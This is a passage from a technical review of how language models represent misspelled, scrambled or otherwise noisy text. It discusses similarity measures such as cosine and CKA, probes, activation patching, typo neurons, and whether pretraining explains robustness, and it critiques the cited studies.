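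The researchers conclude that a word loses 40% to 60% of its "semantic identity" when one letter changes, even with 100 words of context. The correlations don't support that figure. A correlation of 0.5 describes how closely the rankings of two vectors' entries match, and some entries have little to do with meaning. For example, Timkey and van Schijndel report that the entries that dominate cosine are strongly related to a token's position and to punctuation. The study also has no comparison with pairs of unrelated words, and it uses only the last layer, which in GPT-2 and BLOOM is used to predict the next word. It has stronger evidence that words with fewer tokens are more fragile and that raw cosine can hide the damage.

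### Comparing a whole set of texts

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of many texts at once. Put the vectors of *n* clean texts in the rows of a matrix *X* and those of their corrupted versions in the rows of *Y*, then subtract the average from each column. The table *XX*ᵀ contains the similarity of every clean text to every other, and *YY*ᵀ does the same for the corrupted ones. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, write it as

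CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If two questions about France are close together and far from a recipe when clean, CKA is high when the same is true of their misspelled versions.

Rotating or uniformly scaling one set of vectors doesn't change CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because they were comparing separately trained networks, whose dimensions don't correspond. It is a drawback when comparing clean and corrupted text in a single model, because the next layer's weights are fitted to particular directions. Rotated vectors could be useless to that layer and still score 1. CKA also centers each set of vectors, so it would still be 1 if typos shifted every text's vector by the same amount in the same direction.

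Cosine similarity can detect such changes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports both measures, although it compares a model trained on clean examples with one trained on noisy examples, rather than comparing clean and noisy versions of a text. The two models' representations differed even on test examples where the models gave the same answer.

Small samples are a more serious problem. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, generated two unrelated sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 dimensions each, and CKA rated them 0.976 similar. An approximation in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe's *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains why. When both sets have *d* dimensions, it simplifies to

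CKA of random data ≈ *d* / (*d* + *n* + 1),

which gives exactly 0.976 here. Getting the score of random data down to 0.1 would take about 74,000 texts. The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables, where each text is compared with itself. A corrected version, debiased CKA, leaves these entries out, and it gave 0.001 for the same random data.

Even debiased CKA scores should be compared with a baseline, since Tang and colleagues found values of 0.61 to 0.80 between seven pretrained models with no shared origin. Murphy and colleagues recommend getting a baseline by shuffling one set of representations so that each item is paired with the wrong partner. When they did this in comparisons of image models with brain recordings, ordinary CKA hardly changed, while debiased CKA fell to zero. The same check would work here if each clean text were paired with the corrupted version of a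 different text.

CKA can also understate similarity. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) shows that moving 2% of the points far enough can bring CKA close to zero, even though the other 98% are identical. A few sentences that noise has turned into gibberish might therefore produce a low score even if the model represents the clean and corrupted versions of the rest similarly.

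### What a trained probe can detect

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states while leaving the model itself unchanged. A common choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a label as

*P*(label | *h*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where *h* is the hidden state and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A probe that learned to recognise positive reviews from clean text can be tested on misspelled reviews. If its accuracy holds up, the information about sentiment is still there and in much the same form. If accuracy falls but a new probe trained on misspelled reviews does well, the information has survived in a different form.

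Probes can also detect the noise itself. Garg and Beck train one to tell clean hidden states from corrupted ones, and another to predict from the corrupted state whether the model will still answer acceptably. If the first probe succeeds, it shows that the representation isn't fully invariant to noise, but the probe may be relying on a small, consistent difference that never affects an answer.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler check that needs no training. To find the layer where clean and misspelled text are easiest to tell apart, it divides the squared distance between their average states by the spread within the two groups. This ratio misses typos that shift different texts in different directions, because the shifts cancel out in the averages.

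A probe's accuracy shows that information is present, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. Equal accuracies also don't show that two layers are alike, because two uninformative layers can score equally badly without resembling each other. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, probes on early layers scored equally badly whether the model had been trained on clean or noisy examples. Cosine similarity and CKA were needed to show that these layers were similar.

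### Comparing next-word probabilities

With a model that generates text, researchers can bypass the hidden states and compare outputs. Let *P* be the next-word probabilities after the clean prompt, *Q* those after the corrupted prompt, and *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2 their average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log[*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log[*Q*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)],

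with both sums running over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when no word is possible under both. Tao and colleagues used it on 18 models. With 10% of characters replaced, the average ranged from 0.24 for Llama-2-7B to 0.36 for Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, also scored 0.36, so size alone gave no protection.

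The divergence doesn't show whether the most probable word has changed. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 90% and "Lyon" 10% after a clean prompt, and 60% and 40% after a misspelled one. The divergence is 0.063, but "Paris" is still the most probable word. If the probabilities instead go from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55%, the divergence is only 0.005, but "Lyon" becomes the most probable word. This is a good reason to also report how often the most probable word stays the same.

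The measure covers only the next word, so it can miss differences that appear later in a longer answer. It also needs the full set of probabilities, which companies don't usually provide for closed models. Differences in spacing can distort it too. Tao and colleagues' program for deleting words also tidied the spaces between words, so they tidied the clean text in the same way to avoid counting the spacing changes as noise.

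Tao and colleagues found that anisotropy in the middle layers varied widely between model families but did not track how well the models' outputs withstood noise, so hidden states can't simply replace a direct comparison of clean and corrupted text.

### How scores fall as noise increases

All these measures describe one amount of noise at a time. To describe the whole decline, Tao and colleagues fit the curve

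score(*e*) / score(0) = *A* exp(−*ke*) + (1 − *A*),

where *e* is the corruption rate, *k* sets how fast the score falls, *A* is the share of the score that noise can destroy and 1 − *A* is the share that remains however much noise there is. For their nine sentence-embedding models, the score is again the match with human judgements, not the similarity of clean and corrupted vectors. *A* was about 1 for all nine.

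| Noise | *k* | Retention from the curve | Measured retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of words deleted | 1.5 | 86% | 87–89% |
| 30% of words deleted | 1.5 | 64% | 63–65% |
| 10% of characters replaced | 5.7–8.7 | 42–57% | 51–63% |

The curve works well for deleted words, where a single value of *k* fits all nine models. For replaced characters, each model needs its own *k*, and the curve is still six to nine points too low at 10% noise. Fitting the curve to noise rates up to 50% may have made it more accurate at high rates but less accurate at low ones.

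Tao and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve that raises *ke* to a power, and the best power for word deletion was 1.18. A power above 1 means that the first few deletions do slightly less harm than the simple curve predicts, which is consistent with the measured 87–89%. Tao and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as extra damage from the first few deletions.

*k* is higher for character noise partly because that noise is measured per character rather than per word. Character noise of 10% damages about 41% of five-letter words. According to the curve, deleting 41% of words would leave 54% of the score, which is within the range measured for character noise. In these models, a misspelled word may therefore lower the score about as much as a missing one.

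For models that generate text, the score was 1 − JS, and *A* ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. Because JS can't exceed 0.69, this score can't fall below 0.31, even if the clean and noisy predictions have nothing in common.

### An encoder that ignores its input

An encoder that maps every text to the same vector is useless, but it would score perfectly on several of the measures because its output is invariant to typos.

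| Measure | Result for the constant encoder |
|---|---|
| Cosine of clean and corrupted text | 1, a perfect score |
| Share of the gap above unrelated texts | undefined (0/0) |
| CKA | undefined (0/0) |
| Probe for the topic of a text | no better than guessing |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of predictions made from the vector | 0, a perfect score |
| Retention on a balanced yes/no task | 100%, with half the answers wrong |

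Real models can come close to this on raw cosine. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared the final internal states of Mamba, a model without attention, for ten sentences on unrelated subjects such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The average cosine between sentences was 0.9999, but it was 0.453 when each sentence was represented by the average of the model's token outputs instead. A typo test using raw cosine on the final states would therefore show almost perfect robustness, regardless of how the typos affected the model.

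A useful similarity score therefore has to measure whether a corrupted text is closer to its own clean version than to other texts. Kaplan and colleagues did this by checking whether the nearest word vector belonged to the correct word. An encoder that gives every text the same vector would fail their test. Accuracy on clean text also has to stay high, and retention alone doesn't measure that.

However, an encoding that ignores only some differences can lose very little information. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, studied encodings that discard the order of a word's inner letters. Scrambling those letters doesn't change the encoding, but "form" and "from" are encoded identically. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, only 1,372 of about 1.09 million distinct word forms became identical to another word. Some of these are very common,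 and 2.6 million sentences contained at least one. When the researchers hid the ambiguous word, BERT ranked the right candidate first 97% of the time. The rest of each sentence was clean, so the task would probably be harder in a text where every word was scrambled.

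## How an error is carried or repaired through the layers

To test whether a difference between clean and corrupted hidden states affects the answer, or whether later layers undo it, researchers alter the hidden states and measure how the output changes. These interventions give causal evidence that similarity scores can't, since a high cosine similarity that accompanies right answers is only a correlation. Much of what researchers know about recovery from noise is still correlational.

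### Activation patching

Activation patching copies part of a clean run into a corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the clean text and stores its hidden states, then runs it on the corrupted text, replacing the hidden state at a chosen layer and position with the stored clean one. The remaining layers run as usual. If the replacement makes the right answer more likely, the difference between the two hidden states was contributing to the model's error.

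A common measure is the logit, the score a model gives each token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, express the effect of a patch as the share of the damage it undoes:

recovery = 100 × (*O*_patched − *O*_corrupted) / (*O*_clean − *O*_corrupted),

where *O* is any measure of the output. If the right answer has a logit of 8 after the clean text, 2 after the corrupted text and 5 after the patch, recovery is 50%.

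The method requires the clean and corrupted texts to have matching token positions. "Student" is one token and "studebt" is three, so there is no clean vector to replace the one for "eb". Garg and Beck therefore patched only texts with replaced words or shuffled letters, and left out every pair whose token counts differed. Chan and colleagues patched only texts with whole tokens replaced or reordered. Neither experiment covers typos that split a word into more tokens, which are probably the most common kind.

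Patching also shows where a correction from outside would help, which need not be where the model makes corrections of its own.

### From the damaged words to the end of the prompt

To study recovery in a simple setting, Garg and Beck trained two small models on number sequences such as 46, 47, 49, 52, in which each gap is one larger than the last. The models had 4 and 10 layers of attention, no feed-forward networks and at most 4 million parameters. Every number was a single token, and the training sequences contained no errors. The researchers then tested the models on sequences in which they had replaced some of the numbers, but never the last one. When 10% of the numbers were replaced with zeros, the 10-layer model still predicted the right continuation for 95% of sequences. Its accuracy fell to 67% when 30% were replaced and 23% when half were. Some tolerance of errors can evidently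 develop without noise in training.

After the first layer, patching a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching intact positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect came from the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The progression was the same in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, reading comprehension and commonsense questions, although the crossover happened at different depths for different tasks.

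Much of this progression follows from the design of a transformer. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the corrupted positions, so patching any other position has no effect. After the last layer, the model computes the next word from the final position alone, so only patching that position can change the prediction. Beyond this, the experiment shows the depth at which the effect moves, and that intact positions in the middle of the text come to have a larger effect than the corrupted ones, even when the final position is excluded.

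The measurements do not fully support calling this progression "repair". Garg and Beck averaged the absolute change in the logit, so a patch that made the right answer less likely counted as much as one that made it more likely. Their results are causal evidence of where information about the error affects the output, but weaker evidence of where the model corrects it.

The researchers also tested whether recovery depends on particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. They disabled some or all of the eight heads in one layer of the 10-layer model at a time by making them attend equally to every earlier position. With 10% zeros and all eight heads in a layer disabled, accuracy averaged 95.3% across the ten choices of layer, against 94.9% with every head working. If disabling any one layer's heads had stopped recovery completely, the average could not have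 exceeded 90%. No single layer's heads were therefore essential in this model, but several layers may perform the same function and compensate for one another.

### Predicting which inputs a model will recover from

Garg and Beck measure how well hidden states predict recovery using the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen recovery, with ties counting half. Suppose two failures have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two recoveries have 0.6 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum of 1 means every failure scores higher than every recovery.

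In the 10-layer model, the cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted states at the final position stayed near 0.95 in every layer when the model recovered. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. At a fixed corruption rate, the similarity predicted whether the model would recover with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the layer and the type of corruption. The predictions from earlier layers are more informative, since a link is expected in the last layer, where the model computes its answer from that same state.

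Cosine similarity predicted failure less reliably in the pretrained models. On reading comprehension with deleted or replaced words, the states of failed examples drifted away from the clean ones in late layers. With shuffled letters or added irrelevant sentences, and on the other two tasks generally, failures and recoveries often had similar cosines. A linear probe on the whole vector did better, so the vectors contained information about the outcome that cosine didn't capture. Garg and Beck suggest that cosine is less reliable in pretrained models because they have feed-forward networks, which Garg and Beck's small models lack. The few dominant dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel found in older models could also be part of the reason.

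Another drawback of cosine is that it requires the clean text, which a deployed system doesn't have. A probe trained on the final position's state after the first layer needs only the corrupted prompt, and it predicted failure with a mean AUC of 0.78. Flagging the riskiest 10% of prompts would catch 16% to 33% of all failures, and 58% to 77% of the flagged prompts would fail.

That is useful for deciding which prompts to check, but the AUC of 0.78 pools prompts with corruption rates from 10% to 100%. A probe could score well by detecting how badly damaged a prompt is, so the result isn't comparable with the small models' results at a fixed rate. Damage is easy to detect at this depth, since a separate probe on the science questions distinguished clean from corrupted prompts with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 after the first layer.

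It is also unclear what the pretrained models recovered. One science question asked which skin surface produces the most heat when someone rubs their hands. Deleting half of the question left "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?", but the answer options, including "dry palms", stayed intact. A model could choose "dry palms" from the few remaining words and general knowledge, without restoring the question.

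### Does the output respond in proportion to the error?

Garg and Beck also tested whether corruption changes the output in a simple, proportional way. Let *e* be the corrupted state minus the clean state at the final position, and let *g*(*h*) be the right answer's logit as a function of the hidden state *h* at some layer. If the response were a straight line, moving a fraction *α* of the way from the clean state to the corrupted one would change the logit by *α*∇*g* · *e*, where the gradient ∇*g* gives the rate of change for each entry of *h*. The researchers calculated this prediction, then inserted the intermediate state into the model and measured the real change. The gap between the two is

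*r*(*α*) = |*g*(*h*_clean + *αe*) − *g*(*h*_clean) − *α*∇*g* · *e*| ≈ ½*α*²|*e*ᵀ*He*|,

where *H*, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the response curves. If the gradient predicts that the logit will fall by 2 over the full distance and it actually falls by 5, then *r*(1) is 3.

The prediction was close for both recoveries and failures a quarter of the way to the corrupted state. Over the full distance, it was off by four to eight times as much for failures as for recoveries, depending on the comparison. The two groups hardly differed in the first layer and differed most in the last.

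Garg and Beck conclude that failures involve more strongly curved responses, not just larger displacements. They argue that a difference in displacement would keep the ratio between the groups the same at every step, whereas it grew from about two at a quarter of the distance to about four at the full distance. But the formula above also gives a constant ratio for a difference in curvature, because *α*² cancels when one gap is divided by the other. The growth must come from higher-order terms, which matter more the further a state moves, so larger displacements could also produce it. A better test would compare failures and recoveries with equally long *e*. Curvature is clearly associated with failure, and fine-tuning the small model on corrupted sequences both reduced the gap relative to displacement and raised accuracy. Neither result shows that curvature causes failure.

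Very small disturbances seem to have proportional effects. *Chaos in reason* (2026) shifted the vector of one token slightly and followed the change through a model. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Its size in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the original shift. Replacing a word moves the input much further, so this result doesn't conflict with the large gaps that Garg and Beck found.

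### Rebuilding a word from its pieces

The causal evidence is better for one kind of repair, putting a split word back together. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models correctly spelled questions split into single-character tokens. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B, 2 to 9 in Qwen2.5-7B and 31 to 36 in Llama-3.2-3B, depending on the question set.

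One of the text's usual tokens counts as recovered at a given layer if its vector is among the five that best match the hidden state at any position. At the best layer, Gemma recovered about 96% of the tokens, Llama 56% to 71% and Qwen 51% to 55%. Qwen recovered the fewest but lost little accuracy, so the recovery rate doesn't explain why some models lose less accuracy than others.

They then tried to undo the recovery. For a word whose output vector *w* has length 1, the operation

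*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

removes the part of a character's hidden state that points in the word's direction and leaves the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers did this from the early layers onwards, and hardly changed when they started in later layers. In Llama, only about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable early on, yet removing those did most of the harm. Blocking attention between the characters of the same word in early layers also reduced both recovery and accuracy. These interventions indicate that the models use the rebuilt words to answer, and that they do so early. Every letter was correct, however, so the experiment is about split words and not misspelled ones.

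*Word Form Matters* studies scrambled letters, but its evidence is correlational. In Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, the representation of a scrambled word's last token generally became more similar to that of the original word through the layers. The cosine similarity was close to 1 by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but reached only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the largest model, the similarity of badly scrambled words rose and then fell, perhaps because the model had started to treat them as different words.

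Hiding the rest of the sentence made almost no difference to these scores, but context could still be useful. The test words had at least ten letters, which leaves many clues in the word itself. These models also process text from left to right, so words that come later can't affect a scrambled word's own vector. They could still help the model at later positions, where the study didn't measure recovery.

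### Typo neurons and typo heads

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looked for neurons that respond specifically to typos in ten models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. A neuron here is one unit in the middle of a feed-forward network. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan", and the researchers inserted a random letter or digit into an important word of the definition. For comparison, they split the correct spelling into as many tokens as the typo produced. Each neuron's score was its average activation on misspelled definitions minus its average on clean or split definitions, whichever was higher. The top 0.5% of neurons by score counted as typo neurons.

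All ten models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in the first fifth of its layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more in the last fifth. The researchers infer that the early and late neurons fix typos using nearby tokens and that the middle ones use the wider context. They base this inference on earlier theories of what layers at those depths do, because the experiment didn't vary the context.

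To test whether the neurons matter, they set the neurons' outputs to zero in Gemma 2. They did the same with the 1.5% of attention heads whose attention patterns changed most when the text had a typo. The change was mostly that attention spread over more of the text. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean and misspelled definitions.

| Disabled units | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
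|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 86 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 95 |
| Random neurons | 98 / 87 | 99 / 96 | 98 / 94 |
| Typo neurons | 84 / 73 | 93 / 90 | 96 / 91 |
| Random heads | 87 / 80 | 80 / 76 | 35 / 33 |
| Typo heads | 81 / 75 | 89 / 81 | 69 / 67 |

Typo neurons clearly have a causal effect that random neurons don't. But disabling them lowered accuracy on clean definitions at least as much as on misspelled ones in all three models. They seem to be generally useful neurons that become more active when there is a typo, and the experiment gives little evidence that their main function is fixing typos. The evidence for typo heads is even weaker, because disabling random heads did more harm than disabling typo heads in the two larger models. However, the researchers drew the random heads only once and may have included some essential ones by chance.

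A neuron could also activate strongly because a typo disrupts it. In the 9B and 27B models, more of the typo neurons were in early layers when the model answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that fix typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

### Grammatical errors in translation models

A grammatical error usually leaves every word correctly spelled, so a model has to detect it from the rest of the sentence. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) studied this in the translation systems OPUS-MT, M2M100, MBART and NLLB. Each has an encoder that processes the whole source sentence in both directions before a decoder writes the translation. They took sentences from European Parliament debates and put one wrong article, preposition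 or noun number into each.

They first trained a probe on each encoder layer to detect the wrong word. Detection generally improved over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. English article errors were already easy to detect in the first layer, with an F1 score (which combines missed errors and false alarms and has a maximum of 1) of about 0.7. For errors in noun number, the score was almost zero in the first layer and never rose above 0.48 in translation from English to Spanish. In translation from French to Spanish it reached 0.84, probably because French articles and adjectives also show whether a noun is plural.

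The researchers then measured the distance between the wrong words and the correct ones as 1 minus CKA. The distance mostly fell from layer to layer, but for prepositions it fell and then rose again. They interpret the two results together as the encoder detecting an error and then correcting it.

The second half of that interpretation is less well supported for the original models. "Cat" and "cats" in the same place have the same context, so their vectors will become more alike as attention mixes in more of it, whether or not the model corrects the error. Issam and colleagues mention this explanation, but give more weight to the results from models they had fine-tuned on errors, where the distance fell almost to zero and late-layer probes detected the error less reliably. In the original models, the error generally remained detectable in late layers even as the two words grew more similar.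 Because CKA ignores uniform shifts, an encoder could bring the words together by this measure and still mark the error consistently.

To find the attention heads involved, the researchers disabled one head at a time and measured how far the wrong word's vector then was from the correct word's. They call the heads whose removal left the largest distance "robustness heads". These heads tended to attend to relevant words, which for article errors were mainly adjectives and nouns in English and nouns in French. Disabling a head tests its causal effect on the representation, but doesn't show how much the head contributes to a correct translation.

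### Layers that change most and layers that matter most

Two studies from 2026 suggest that researchers can't find the source of a failure by looking for the layer where the hidden states change most, because larger changes don't necessarily do more damage.

Chan and colleagues compared six kinds of noise in four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, and found that the ranking of the noise types depended on the measure. In the smallest GPT-2 with 30% noise, random characters changed the generated text most. Their edit distance from the clean output was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.58 for random tokens. Average loss, however, was higher for random tokens (8.6) than for random characters (7.2). CKA was lowest for random characters and keyboard typos, but these also change the number of tokens, so the low scores could come largely from comparing the wrong words with each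 other.

They also patched individual attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. Restoring a head's clean output tended to help more for strong copying heads, which raise the probability of the tokens they attend to. With random tokens, the rank correlation between copying strength and recovery of the loss was 0.74, and 0.73 after controlling for the head's layer and the size of its weights. The patches are interventions, but the link with copying is a correlation across heads, and the researchers don't claim that copying causes the recovery.

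Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, asked whether the layers that change most are the ones that cause failures. They gave five models arithmetic word problems with typos, scanning errors and other noise, and measured the change at each layer as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the averaged token vectors of the clean and noisy versions. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, the change started large and shrank by 21% to 60% by the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, it started small and grew with depth for most kinds of noise. The measure has no baseline for unrelated texts at each layer, so some of these differences may reflect how close together the vectors generally are at each layer.

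Three other kinds of typing error changed Llama-3's last layer four to five times as much as Phi-3.5's, yet Llama-3 lost fewer of its correct answers. It kept 87% to 90% of the answers it had got right on clean text, while Phi-3.5 kept 60% to 72%.

The researchers then took problems that a model had solved only in clean form and replaced its hidden states from the noisy version with those from the clean version, one layer at a time. This restored the most answers in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and in the first few layers of Llama-3. The replacement tended to help more in layers where the noise had changed the states less, with a correlation between benefit and size of change of −0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3.

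The greater benefit of patching early layers is roughly what one would expect for Llama-3, where the changes grow with depth. A clean state in an early layer improves the input to every later layer, while one in a late layer leaves most of the computation unchanged. The result for Phi-3.5 is more surprising because both the changes and the benefit of patching were largest in the early layers. These findings would be consistent if the initial spike in changes lasted only about one layer.

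The correlations are also less certain than they look, because neighbouring layers are so alike that Labiosa and colleagues estimate only three to five independent observations per model. To check the method, they patched every layer at once, which should restore the clean answer. This worked for all of the failed problems in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3, but for only 60% in Gemma-2-9B and 67% in Qwen2.5-7B, and neither of the latter two models showed the negative correlation. The finding therefore rests mainly on Phi-3.5 and Llama-3. It still shows that the layer with the largest change can be the wrong place to look for the cause.

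Trained repairs also worked poorly in the layers where patching helped. Labiosa and colleagues added small trainable components, called adapters, to about five layers at a time and trained them on noisy problems. In the three models with usable results, adapters in the early layers lowered accuracy on noisy problems by 0.6 to 6.4 percentage points, and the largest loss, 7.8 points, came from adapters in layers 8 to 11 of Qwen2.5-7B. Adapters in the last layers did no harm, but the largest gain was only 1.1 points. A patch supplies the exact clean state for one damaged input, whereas an adapter changes how the model processes every input, including clean ones. On clean problems, the hidden states changed in every layer after the adapter, and the total change was largest for adapters in the earliest layers.

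## What ordinary pretraining already provides

Most of the models discussed so far had no special training for noisy text, yet they often recover from it. Common pretraining tasks don't directly train this ability, because none of them compares a clean text with a misspelled version. The models may have learned it from the misspellings in ordinary web text, but the evidence is indirect, and there are several other possible explanations.

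### What each task damages and predicts

| Task | What training damages | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Masked-word prediction (BERT) | 15% of tokens, most of them hidden behind a mask symbol | the original tokens at those positions |
| Replaced-token detection (ELECTRA, 2020) | about 15% of tokens, replaced with a smaller model's guesses | whether each token is original or replaced |
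| Reconstruction of a whole text (BART, 2019) | stretches of text, hidden behind mask symbols, and the order of sentences | the complete original |
| Reconstruction of missing stretches (T5) | 15% of tokens, in stretches of about three | the missing stretches |
| Next-word prediction (GPT, Llama) | nothing | the next token |

The loss for masked-word prediction is −Σ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x̂*), where *x̂* is the text with some tokens hidden and the sum runs over the positions to predict. BART and T5 use the same kind of loss, summed over the tokens they have to write. These losses score only the predicted tokens. None of the standard tasks includes a term that directly penalizes differences between the representations of clean and misspelled text, such as ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*x̃*)‖², where *h*(*x*) and *h*(*x̃*) are the vectors for the clean and misspelled versions.

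Filling in a mask is also quite different from reading a typo. Suppose training hides "student" in "The student handed in her essay". The mask symbol shows exactly where the damage is and gives no false clues, so the model is trained only to work out the word from the rest of the sentence. If it receives "studebt" instead, split into the tokens "stud", "eb" and "t", nothing marks them as damaged. The model has to detect that they don't belong there and together stand for one word, then combine the context with the letters that are still correct.

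BERT's pretraining replaces a tenth of the tokens the model has to predict, or 1.5% of the text, with random tokens instead of masks. A random token is slightly closer to a typo than a mask is, and it teaches the model that input tokens can be wrong. But it is usually spelled nothing like the original, so it doesn't teach the model that "studebt" looks like "student".

BERT proved fragile to typos. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) found that typos did the most harm in a sentence's informative words, which are probably the hardest to guess from context. Hitting a wrong key did more harm than inserting or deleting a letter.

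In replaced-token detection, a smaller model replaces some tokens, for example "student" with "teacher", and the main model classifies each token as original or replaced. Its final vectors for the two kinds of token must therefore differ, which is almost the opposite of invariance. This training might help a model notice typos, but it doesn't teach the model to restore the intended word, and the replacements are usually real words, unlike many typos.

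BART's pretraining task is the closest to text repair, because the model has to write out the whole original. Each missing stretch is replaced by a single mask symbol, whatever its length, so the model must also predict how many tokens are missing. That could help with dropped words, but the mask still shows where the gap is, and the remaining words keep their original spelling.

In one comparison, models pretrained to repair corrupted text seemed to handle noise better than models pretrained to predict the next word. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* fine-tuned nine models on three tasks and tested them on clean and noisy text. Noise lowered scores by an average of 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points for five sizes of mT5, a multilingual T5, and by 3.3 and 3.6 points for two masked-word models. The two next-word models, Falcon and BLOOM, lost 3.7 and 4.3 points.

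The researchers suggest the training task is part of the reason, but mT5 also learned from far more text. Much of the difference came from finding names in sentences, where BLOOM lost more than 8 points. A next-word model like BLOOM can't use the words after a name to label it, so its reading direction could explain the result just as well.

### What next-word prediction rewards

Next-word prediction trains the model on text as people wrote it, including their mistakes. The loss is lowest when the model's probability for each word matches how often that word follows the given context. If writers continue the same way after "studebt" as after "student", the model does best by making the same predictions after both. Training therefore indirectly rewards similar outputs for correct and misspelled text, but only when the errors are common in the training text or resemble common ones.

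Ordinary pretraining rewards a model for remembering the errors it has read. A text with one typo probably contains more, so the model predicts better if it keeps track of how careless the writer is. It also has to predict typos at the rate people make them.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) describes an idealised case in which each sentence of a clean text independently gets a typo with some small probability. With 100 sentences and a probability of 5%, a text has five typos on average, and fewer than 1% of texts have none. The version without typos can still be the most likely single text, but a model that learned this distribution perfectly would produce typos too.

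Models do worse at programming when they copy errors from the prompt into their code. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the words and spacing in a set of programming problems. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 37% to 1%, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 48% to 2%. The models often copied the errors into their code, such as "numbe r" for "number", which stops a program from running even if its logic is right.

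### Did models learn from natural misspellings?

The clearest evidence that models became more robust without special training comes from translation. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared OPUS, a group of small models that each translate in one direction, with three newer systems. NLLB translates between 202 languages, Tower builds on Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The researchers misspelled 10% to 100% of the words and fitted a straight line to the decline in COMET, a translation quality score. The slope estimates how many points a system would lose if every word contained an error. These are the results from English to French:

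| System | Parameters | Clean score | Points lost, swapped letters | Points lost, neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 0.2 billion | 87.7 | 71 | 73 |
| NLLB | 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 22 | 25 |
| Tower | 7 billion | 88.8 | 19 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | undisclosed | 88.8 | 4 | 8 |

The systems translated clean text almost equally well, and none of the open ones used a technique meant to make them robust to noise. The newer systems also lost less quality on real tweets, which came with hand-corrected versions. From English to German, the errors in the tweets lowered estimated translation quality by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

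Size and training in many languages alone don't explain why NLLB lost less than OPUS. M2M, an older multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS, while a version of NLLB of about the same size as M2M did about as well as the larger NLLB.

The tokenizer may account for some of the gap. When every English word had a wrong-key typo, tokens per word rose from 1.25 to 2.71 for OPUS but only from 1.40 to 2.20 for NLLB. But the Korean results suggest that the tokenizer isn't the main cause. When every word had two letters swapped, Tower's tokens matched the clean ones much better than NLLB's did (50 against 28, out of 100), yet Tower lost slightly more translation quality into English.

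Peters and Martins don't establish the cause. Exposure to misspellings in web text is a plausible one, but they didn't count misspellings in any system's training data.

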